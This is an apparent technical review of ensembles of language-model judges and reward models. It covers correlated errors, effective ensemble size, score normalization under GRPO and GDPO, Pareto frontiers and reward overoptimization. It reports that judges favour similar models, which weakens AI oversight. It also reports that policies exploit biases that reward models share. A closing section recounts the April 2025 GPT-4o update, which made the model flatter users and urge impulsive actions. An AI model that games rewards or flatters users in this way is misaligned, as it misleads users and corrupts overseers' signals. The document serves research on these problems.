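Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 items of natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority label. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Correlations for the 36 pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so no pair came close to having opposing errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for simulated independent judges. On two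 similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli found that rewording the prompt and raising the sampling temperature changed almost nothing, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effective number to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped either. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Item difficulty explains little of the shortfall from independence. When the simulated judges found hard items harder, as the real ones did, the shortfall shrank by only 7%, or 14% with finer difficulty levels.

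This test records only whether a judge is right or wrong, so two judges count as making the same error even when opposing biases lead them to choose different wrong labels. Kohli's other test, on the preference benchmark RewardBench, avoids this problem because a judge choosing between two responses can be wrong in only one way. It is also closer to what reward models do. The correlation there was higher, at 0.44.

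In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. The rate was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% for 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. Sharing a company or an architecture raised these rates by 2 to 8 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies and architectures. In another test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their errors, measured as signed distances from a human rating, had a correlation of about 0.65.

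Other studies of signed errors agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some shared error is unavoidable in forecasting because unlikely events surprise everyone, but this affects human forecasters too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.59 among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

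Newer models don't look more independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of questions. For reward models specifically, the best figure comes from an audit by Afrin and Shihab, who found that four were worth about one and a half independent models. The table gathers these results. Effective numbers are calculated from the correlations where the source gives only those, and the correlation for the reward models is calculated from their effective number.

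| Source | Task | Members | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | language inference | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | choosing the better response | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Chen | mixed, mostly easy questions | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chen | hard multiple-choice questions | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | rating résumés | 20 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
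| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | numerical estimates | 30 draws | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Afrin and Shihab | scoring small models' responses | 4 reward models | 0.52–0.56 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.8–1.9 |

Most of these correlations were computed across questions, with one answer per model per question. During training, a reward model ranks many responses to the same prompt, and the correlation between models' errors within a prompt could be higher or lower. Still, none of the averages is negative or near zero.

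Capability seems to make this worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two models that are right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would show, and observed agreement takes account of the probabilities that the models give to each answer. A value of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. The researchers warn that this could undermine panels of models used as judges.

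Stronger members can be the better choice even when their errors are more correlated. With many members, the error variance left after averaging is about ρσ², where σ² is each member's error variance and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. If a better generation of models halves σ² but raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.6, the remaining variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3 times the old σ².

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as correct or incorrect, without seeing the right answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for true accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate. This is probably because, as Kim and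 colleagues describe, a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. If all the members of an ensemble come from the policy's model family, they may likewise share a bias towards the policy's mistakes, though neither study tested this with reward models.

### When a second member makes things worse

The formula so far assumes that all members are equally good. Suppose instead that the second member's error has a standard deviation s times that of the first. Their equal average has an error variance of σ²(1 + s² + 2ρs)/4, which is lower than the first member's own variance only if

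s² + 2ρs < 3

If two members' errors are exactly opposed, the second can be up to three times as bad as the first and still be worth an equal share in the average, a threshold that Herzog and Hertwig derived. The limit falls to 1.7 times for unrelated errors, 1.4 at ρ = 0.4 and 1.1 at the forecasters' 0.77. So at the correlations researchers have measured, a member must be nearly as good as the best one to be worth an equal share.

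This helps explain why Kohli's best judge could match or beat the full panel. Dropping a judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Gemini was not the least accurate judge, but its errors correlated with Claude's (0.60) and GPT-4o's (0.52), so its vote mostly repeated theirs. However, a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best, and without it, averaging is safer than guessing which one to use.

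Another weakness of the effective number as a guide is that it summarizes only how pairs of members' errors correlate, which doesn't determine how often all the members fail at once. For example, three judges might each be wrong on half of the items, with no correlation between any two judges' errors. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the items. But the pairwise figures would be the same if the number of wrong judges were always odd, in which case all three would be wrong on a quarter of the items, or always even, in which case all three would never be wrong together.

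Chen proves the general point and gives an example with real models. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The answers were marked right or wrong, but the concern also applies to reward scores, because training pushes the model towards responses that every member overrates. An ensemble that counts as two members on typical responses may count as fewer on those.

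### Reward models that lean in opposite directions

Pairs of reward models with opposing biases are rare, and the best natural example concerns values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts asking for one word naming the greatest or worst thing in the world, and had each reward model score a list of possible answers. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to distinguish agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which are about individual goals, from communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which are about relationships.

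On the question about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the models reward different things. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They also appeared among the highest-scoring words, which matter most for training. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

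The paper traces the difference to the language models on which the reward models are built. Gemma and Llama give different probabilities to the same words, both before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama versions, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

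To rule out differences in preference data, they then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs of different sizes on a second dataset, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But two published reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method preserves more of the underlying language model. A reward model built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap with either of the others.

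So a developer can get opposing leanings by choosing different base models, at least while preference data is limited. These leanings are opposing biases only if they lie on either side of what people want, which the study doesn't test because it compares reward models with each other and not with human answers. Even the Llama-based models put more communion words than agency words in their top ten. If people leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based models, both groups would err towards agency, and averaging them would leave a larger error than using the Gemma-based models alone.

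Christian and colleagues trained reward models but no policy, and no published experiment seems to have trained a policy on such a pair. The algebra gives a clear prediction, though. Under a KL penalty, the policy's odds of answering "freedom" instead of "love" are its starting odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between the two words' scores. Averaging two reward models on the same scale averages their values of Δ, so

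odds under the average = √(odds under the Llama-based model × odds under the Gemma-based model)

Suppose that the policy would prefer "freedom" by 4 to 1 if trained on the Llama-based model alone, and "love" by 9 to 1 if trained on the Gemma-based model alone. If trained on the average of the two, it would prefer "love" by 3 to 2. This compromise removes bias only if people want "freedom" 40% of the time, and the reward models' scores don't show whether they do.

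The pair might still help delay overoptimization, since a policy could gain less by drifting towards either set of words. But if the two models share biases stronger than their leans towards agency or communion, their errors will be positively correlated overall, like those of other pairs.

### What disagreement can reveal

It would be convenient to judge an ensemble by how much its members disagree, since this requires no labels. Afrin and Shihab show why it doesn't work. If c is the part of the error that all members share and u is a member's own, independent part, the average's error variance is again Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected spread of the scores around their mean is

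E[spread] = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared part of the error, c, does not affect the spread. Consider an ensemble of four with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. Its members hardly disagree, with a spread of 0.075, but its average has an error variance of 1.025. Another ensemble of four, with no shared error and Var(u) = 1, has ten times the spread but about a quarter of the error variance. The table of correlations shows that two members disagree most when their biases are exactly opposite, which is also when their average is exactly right.

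From the scores alone, a developer cannot tell whether all members share a bias. If every member gives a short answer 3 points and a long answer 5, the long answer may be two points better, or every member may overrate length by the same amount. To distinguish these cases, the developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or strong assumptions about the form of the errors.

Errors in an outside measure can be mistaken for errors the members share. If every member's score is compared with the same noisy human rating, a rating that is too low makes all the members' scores seem too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the estimated shared variance and nothing to the spread. In one of their simulations, the average's true error variance was 0.625, but the estimate was 1.63 when the measure had a noise variance of 1. Some of the correlations in the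 table are probably too high for this reason, especially those measured against one rater's judgment of a résumé or, as with the four reward models, against another reward model. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.44 if the noise had a quarter of the variance of each member's error. This is less of a concern for Kohli's figures because each item has 100 human labels.

Evidence that disagreement is a weak signal dates back to an early study of reward-model ensembles, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022). Gleave and Irving tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by asking people only about the comparisons on which the members disagreed most. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, but had a new random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the preference data, which compared summaries. Choosing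 comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

To find out why, they trained one reward model on all the human data, treated it as the ground truth, and measured how far the ensemble's predictions were from it on each comparison. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The test was also lenient, because any bias that the ground-truth model shared with the ensemble didn't count as an error.

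Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models separately instead. Afrin and Shihab's formulas fit this explanation. Members that start from the same weights can inherit the same error. That error is part of c, so it can't be detected from disagreement among the members.

### What search does with correlated errors

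Correlation matters more when a policy or sampler is searching for high scores. Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much an ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of K candidates, √(2v · log K), rises by only 41% when K goes from 32 to 1,024. The expected loss of quality compared with the best available candidate is at most twice this bound.

Since v is roughly the variance of the average's error, σ²/J_eff, an ensemble choosing among K candidates has the same bound as a single member choosing among K^(1/J_eff). Nine independent members choosing among 256 candidates would be about as safe as one member choosing among two. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, nine members are only as safe as one member choosing among 13, and an unlimited number would be as safe as one choosing among 9, which is still a real gain over a single member choosing among all 256.

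These are upper bounds, and the one on lost quality is loose. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. The theory also requires that extreme errors be rare, and that the errors keep behaving this way as the search goes on. Training can break the second condition because it moves the policy towards responses that were not in the reward models' training data.

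In their test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab used 320 problems from the GSM8K dataset and answers from a model with 360 million parameters. They formed all 31 possible ensembles from their five reward models, using 120 problems for fitting and another 120 for the final test. They also tried six ways of using the scores. The results below are for all five reward models and 32 candidates.

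| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| The single member that did best on the fitting data | 9 |
| A statistical model of the members' shared errors | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights that minimize the estimated error variance | 13 |

Random choice would have found about four, and perfect choice 44. The three rules at the bottom beat the plain mean by one problem, a difference that could easily be chance. Ensembling itself gave a modest but detectable gain of 2.8 percentage points over the average member (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The best single member overrated its chosen answers by more than the mean did, and only the variance-minimizing weights matched the mean on this measure.

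This test is too small to show that the rules are equally good. The interval for the best single member runs from 6.7 points worse than the mean to 0.8 points better. Three of the five reward models are versions of the same DeBERTa model, so the ensemble had little diversity for any rule to use. The other two, built on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, are also old. The model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, and mathematics problems have a single correct answer, so the biases of tone and length that matter in open-ended chat have little effect. Afrin and Shihab also devised a guarantee that a developer could compute for a particular ensemble from labelled data, but they set aside only 80 problems for it, and the result was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 labelled pairs of answers.

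## Setting scales and weights: where a policy trained on several rewards lands

The averages so far put all the members on one scale, but published reward models use different scales. The gap between two scores reflects the model's confidence in a preference, so a model trained on clear-cut comparisons will tend to spread its scores more widely than one trained on close calls. A developer who adds their scores together unintentionally gives the first model more influence.

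### Equal weights and unequal influence

Suppose A and B score three answers to the same prompt. Normalizing a member's scores means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both taken over those three answers.

| Answer | A | B | Raw sum | A, normalized | B, normalized | Sum after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
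| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

The raw sum ranks the answers exactly as A does. B's ranking could not change this order, because A's scores are four points apart and B's differ by at most two. After normalization, both members affect the ranking, and the second answer scores highest.

In general, a member's influence is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores across responses to the same prompt. If members A and B have uncorrelated scores and equal weights, and A's standard deviation is four times B's, then A contributes 16/17, or about 94%, of the variance of the sum.

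Mismatched scales can also spoil a cancellation. Take the mirror-image pair from the case for averaging, but let B's scores be three times as large:

r_A = q + k·f and r_B = 3(q − k·f), so r_A + r_B = 4(q − (k/2)·f)

The sum keeps half of B's bias. If quality and length are uncorrelated, normalizing each reward model's scores before adding them restores the exact cancellation, because the two models differ only in scale and in the sign of their bias.

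Normalizing gives the members equal influence on the sum without making their biases equal. Suppose quality q and length f are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the two members are q + f and q − f/2. Weights of one third and two thirds cancel the length bias, while equal weights leave a bias of 0.25. Dividing each member by its standard deviation (1.41 and 1.12) gives weights of 0.44 and 0.56, which leave a bias of 0.16. Normalizing helps a little here because the more biased member has a larger standard deviation and so gets less weight, but a developer has to measure the biases to find the weights that cancel them.

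The standard deviation has to come from answers to the same prompt. For example, a member's average score might vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, while its scores for any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The variation between prompts does not affect which answer wins, but dividing by the standard deviation over the whole dataset (5.1) instead of 1 would cut this member's influence to a fifth.

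Normalizing each prompt separately has a drawback too. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a member's scores differ mostly by noise, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives that noise as much influence as a real difference. Dividing all of a member's scores by its typical within-prompt standard deviation avoids this.

### Normalizing before or after the sum

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then normalize the sum. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation changes the size of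 the training step but not the balance between the rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on translating music notation into programs, points out that a reward with high variance can therefore still dominate.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each reward within the group, adding the results, and then rescaling the totals over the whole training batch. Its example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, GRPO gives the same two numbers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Before the batch rescaling, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

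Neither GRPO nor GDPO favors any response when two equally weighted rewards are exact opposites. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so all of GRPO's advantages are zero. They say GDPO handles this case better because each reward has nonzero advantages on its own. But with equal weights, those advantages (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for one reward, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the other) also add up to zero for every response.

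The experiments tested the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. In the tool-calling task, one reward checked the format of the response and the other checked whether it called the right tools. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. The AIME results below come from a competition exam.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
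|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures in every row, with the same rewards and data. However, the AIME differences come from only 30 problems, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other benchmarks, such as MATH, where the 7B model scored 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem. On the tool-calling task, accuracy without the division was 29.3%, similar to ordinary GRPO, but the policy got the format right 0% of the time.

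### Every positive weighting lands on the frontier

Suppose a policy maximizes w_A·R_A + w_B·R_B, where R_A and R_B are its average scores from the two members and both weights are positive. If another policy had a higher value for one of these scores and at least as high a value for the other, its weighted sum would be higher too, which contradicts the assumption. The policy is therefore on the objective frontier. With a KL penalty, the same argument applies if closeness to the starting policy counts as a third objective.

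We can draw the frontier using the earlier model, in which quality q and feature f are normally distributed. Suppose the ensemble's two members assign rewards q + f and q − f. Shifting the means of q and f by m_q and m_f gives a KL divergence of (m_q² + m_f²)/2 nats. The table below shows the best policy for each weighting when the divergence is limited to half a nat. The last column adds a second feature, g, that both members overrate, making their rewards q + f + g and q − f + g.

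| Weight on A | A's average score | B's average score | True quality | True quality with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The pairs of scores lie on a quarter circle, and changing the weights moves the policy along it. All five policies are on the frontier, but their true quality differs by up to 40%. Someone who saw only the members' scores would have no reason to prefer the middle row, which is best only because the two biases happen to be equal.

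With the shared bias g, the combined score is q + (2w − 1)·f + g, where w is the weight on A. Training therefore raises g exactly as much as quality, whatever the weights. At equal weights, both members give the policy an average score of 1.41, compared with 1.00 without the shared bias. The frontier appears to have moved outwards, but true quality has fallen from 1.00 to 0.71. Some point on the members' frontier matches what training on true quality would give only if true quality lies in the members' cone.

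For a fixed KL budget, changing the reward weights can't take a policy beyond the frontier. Better training can bring it closer, and a new source of information, such as human labels on a bias that all the members share, can change which frontier training targets. In practice, nobody knows the true frontier of a language model. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that an observed frontier belongs to a particular training procedure, and that better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm could improve on it. GDPO's advantage over GRPO is an example, since neither the rewards nor the data changed.

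Rewarded soups is a way to trace the frontier with less training. Rame and colleagues trained one policy per reward from the same starting model, then averaged the policies' parameters in different proportions, rather than training a policy for each weighting of the rewards. Averaging works because networks that start from the same pretrained model tend to stay close enough for their average to perform well too. They compared the soups with training on weighted sums, using the language model LLaMA-7B and two reward models for summaries, one focused on completeness and one on factual accuracy. They measured the area between each frontier and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soups scored 0.367 and the weighted sums 0.340, and on Reddit posts they scored 1.176 and 1.186. The two methods found practically the same frontier, but the soups needed only two training runs.

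Changing the weights doesn't always move the policy much. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The length reward was much easier to earn, and in the smaller model's training runs the policy had reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps. A sharp corner in the frontier would explain why the weights had so little effect, because many different weightings have their optimum at the same corner.

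It worked better to change the reward itself so that a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, smaller changes in the weights had the expected effect.

### Does a weighted sum miss part of the frontier?

A common objection to fixed weights is that they can't reach concave stretches, where the frontier bends inwards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to vary the weights during training. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. The weights set the line's slope. Whatever the slope, the line never stops inside a dent, because it can always slide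 further out to a point on the rim.

Whether the frontier has a dent depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which A and B score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the policy must always give the same answer, all three are on the frontier, because none is at least as good as another on both scores. No weights select the third, because with weights that add up to one, its total is 0.4 and the better of the other two gets at least 0.5.

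If the policy can choose at random, a coin flip between the first two answers averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third answer on both scores. The third answer is then no longer on the frontier, and the dent disappears. Random choice removes such dents in general because a policy's average score is linear in its response probabilities. Mixing two policies in different proportions gives every point on the straight line between their scores, so the achievable set is convex. It stays convex under a KL limit, since any mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it.

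A language model gives some probability to every response, so in principle it can represent such mixtures, but finding them is harder. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, note that the problem is well behaved if one optimizes directly over how often the policy takes each action, but not if one adjusts a network's parameters, as training does. The objection by Lu and colleagues therefore applies to policies that always give one answer, to best-of-n, which picks one response from each set of candidates, and to networks that training can't bring to the right mixture. It doesn't prove that the frontier of an unrestricted language model has dents.

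When the frontier is straight, as it is in the length example with absolute distance, a policy trained with any unequal weights ends up entirely at one extreme, unless a KL penalty keeps some probability on both.

Average scores can also hide what individual users receive. Under the coin flip, half of users get an answer that scores zero on A, and the other half get one that scores zero on B. For a medical question where A measures helpfulness and B measures safety, most people would probably prefer to always get the third answer.

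### A sum that acts like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, looked for a sum that would favour such answers. They call a response good on some property if it would be preferred to a reference response, whose score is r_ref. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). If the judgments on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

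u(x, y) = Σ log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i,ref(x))

Below the reference, each term rises almost in proportion to the score. Above it, the term flattens out, so a very high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another. For example, a response with a 90% probability of beating the references on each of two properties has the same total raw score, 4.39, as one with probabilities of 45% and 99%. With the transformed scores, the first response's probability relative to the second's rises by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8, at β = 1.

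The flattening also weakens the incentive to exploit a single reward model. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by 10 under raw scores but by only 1.01 under transformed ones. Few reward models can reliably make such a fine distinction.

To test the method, they trained a small language model from Google's PaLM 2 family to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at the same KL divergence, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. At low KL, where there was little overoptimization to prevent, they attribute the gain to the "and" effect. The gap was largest at high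 KL, where the raw sum's results deteriorated. But the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data, so it may have missed biases that came from the data.

The reference scores matter as much as the formula. The transformation did worse than raw scores when every prompt's reference score was zero, as expected, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Reference scores also act as weights, since a developer can make one property count for more by raising its reference score.

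The independence assumption fits helpfulness and harmlessness better than it fits an ensemble whose members all estimate the same quality. With two copies of one reward model, the product would count the same estimate twice, as if the second were independent evidence for the first.

With opposing biases, the transformation can even create a compromise that a plain average avoids. Suppose the members are q + f and q − f, both references are zero, and two answers have quality 0, one with f = 0 and one with f = 2. The plain sum is 0 for both, which is correct because they are equally good. The transformed sum is −1.39 for the first and −2.25 for the second, so training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 0.42. The formula favours answers on which the members agree, whether or not those answers are better. Taking the minimum over the members does this too, and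 the transformed sum is a softer version of it.

### Correlated rewards and when to stop

Moskovitz and colleagues studied how far to optimize each reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. METEOR measured overlap with a human reply, and the other reward checked whether the response had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for human ratings, they used the average of six automatic measures of wording and variety.

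They first trained on one reward at a time and found, as Gao and colleagues had, that the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak a proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs, as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the proxy points found separately. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards, which means that raising one also changes the other, so a stopping point measured for one reward alone is no longer right for the pair.

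They used the joint peak as a target. Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to match its target value. Throughout training, each reward's weight rises when that reward is too low and falls when it is too high. This gave a better final evaluation score than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower did worse, as did the targets found for each reward separately.

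The weights in this method can become negative, and training then lowers the corresponding reward. The policy then ends up inside the ensemble members' frontier by design, giving up scores that no longer reflect quality. The evaluation measure makes this possible by providing information that the two rewards lack.

The study offers some evidence about correlation but doesn't establish a general rule. It used one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation between them, and the researchers chose the evaluation measure so that overoptimization would appear. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model, taking the most cautious stopping point from several runs.

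### Two recent methods

Lu and colleagues also change the weights during training, but without a target. Their main method increases a reward's weight when its gradient is large, a sign that the model still has much to learn, and when learning it also helps with the other rewards. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning. The model learned brevity quickly, and the weight on it soon fell from a third to about a fifth. Accuracy gained most of the weight that brevity lost. The table gives averages over the best checkpoints from each GRPO run.

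| Weights | Accuracy | Response length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, favouring brevity and clarity, other training settings | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

Compared with the first three rows, changing the weights shortened responses by about 200 tokens without reducing accuracy, which is an outward move. But in the last row, which comes from another experiment in the same paper with a constant learning rate instead of a declining one, fixed weights did almost exactly as well. The gain seems to come from more efficient training, which ordinary tuning can also provide, so it is weak evidence that fixed weights can't reach this part of the frontier.

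With RLOO, a different training algorithm, changing the weights made responses shorter and clearer than the best fixed weights did, but one point less accurate. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains for two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter responses were consistently less accurate. So the method helped when the policy could still improve on several rewards at once, but did little when improving on one meant doing worse on another.

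*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces a stricter method, PAMA. At each step, it chooses the weights that bring the combined advantage as close to zero as possible. If one reward's advantage is positive and another's is negative, the two cancel. If all are positive, the result is the smallest of them. PAMA also ignores negative advantages, so the policy learns only from outputs whose advantage is positive under every reward.

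This filter is appealing when A and B have opposite length biases. If an answer is merely longer, A rewards it and B doesn't, so it has no effect on training. An answer that is better at the same length gets through. But the filter may also block a longer answer that readers need, and it doesn't stop an answer that exploits a bias both models share.

He and Maghsudi prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. Every smooth optimum on the frontier is such a point, but points short of the frontier can be too. In their experiments, PAMA reached higher rewards on both objectives than a fixed weighted sum when training GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews and Llama 2 7B to give long, harmless answers. An exact maximum of the weighted sum would already be on the frontier, where no policy could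 beat it on both objectives, so the fixed-weight runs must have stopped short of that maximum, and PAMA's higher rewards show better optimization in those runs.

The advantage didn't carry over to mathematics. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of PAMA because the original code was not public. Their version reached about 36% accuracy with responses of more than 1,900 tokens, far behind fixed weights on all three objectives. It may differ from the original in ways that matter. A rule requiring every reward to agree may also leave too little to learn from when there are three rewards, each worth 0 or 1.

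### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward can shift the balance among existing rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this may have happened to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update completed on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

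OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the shift toward sycophancy.

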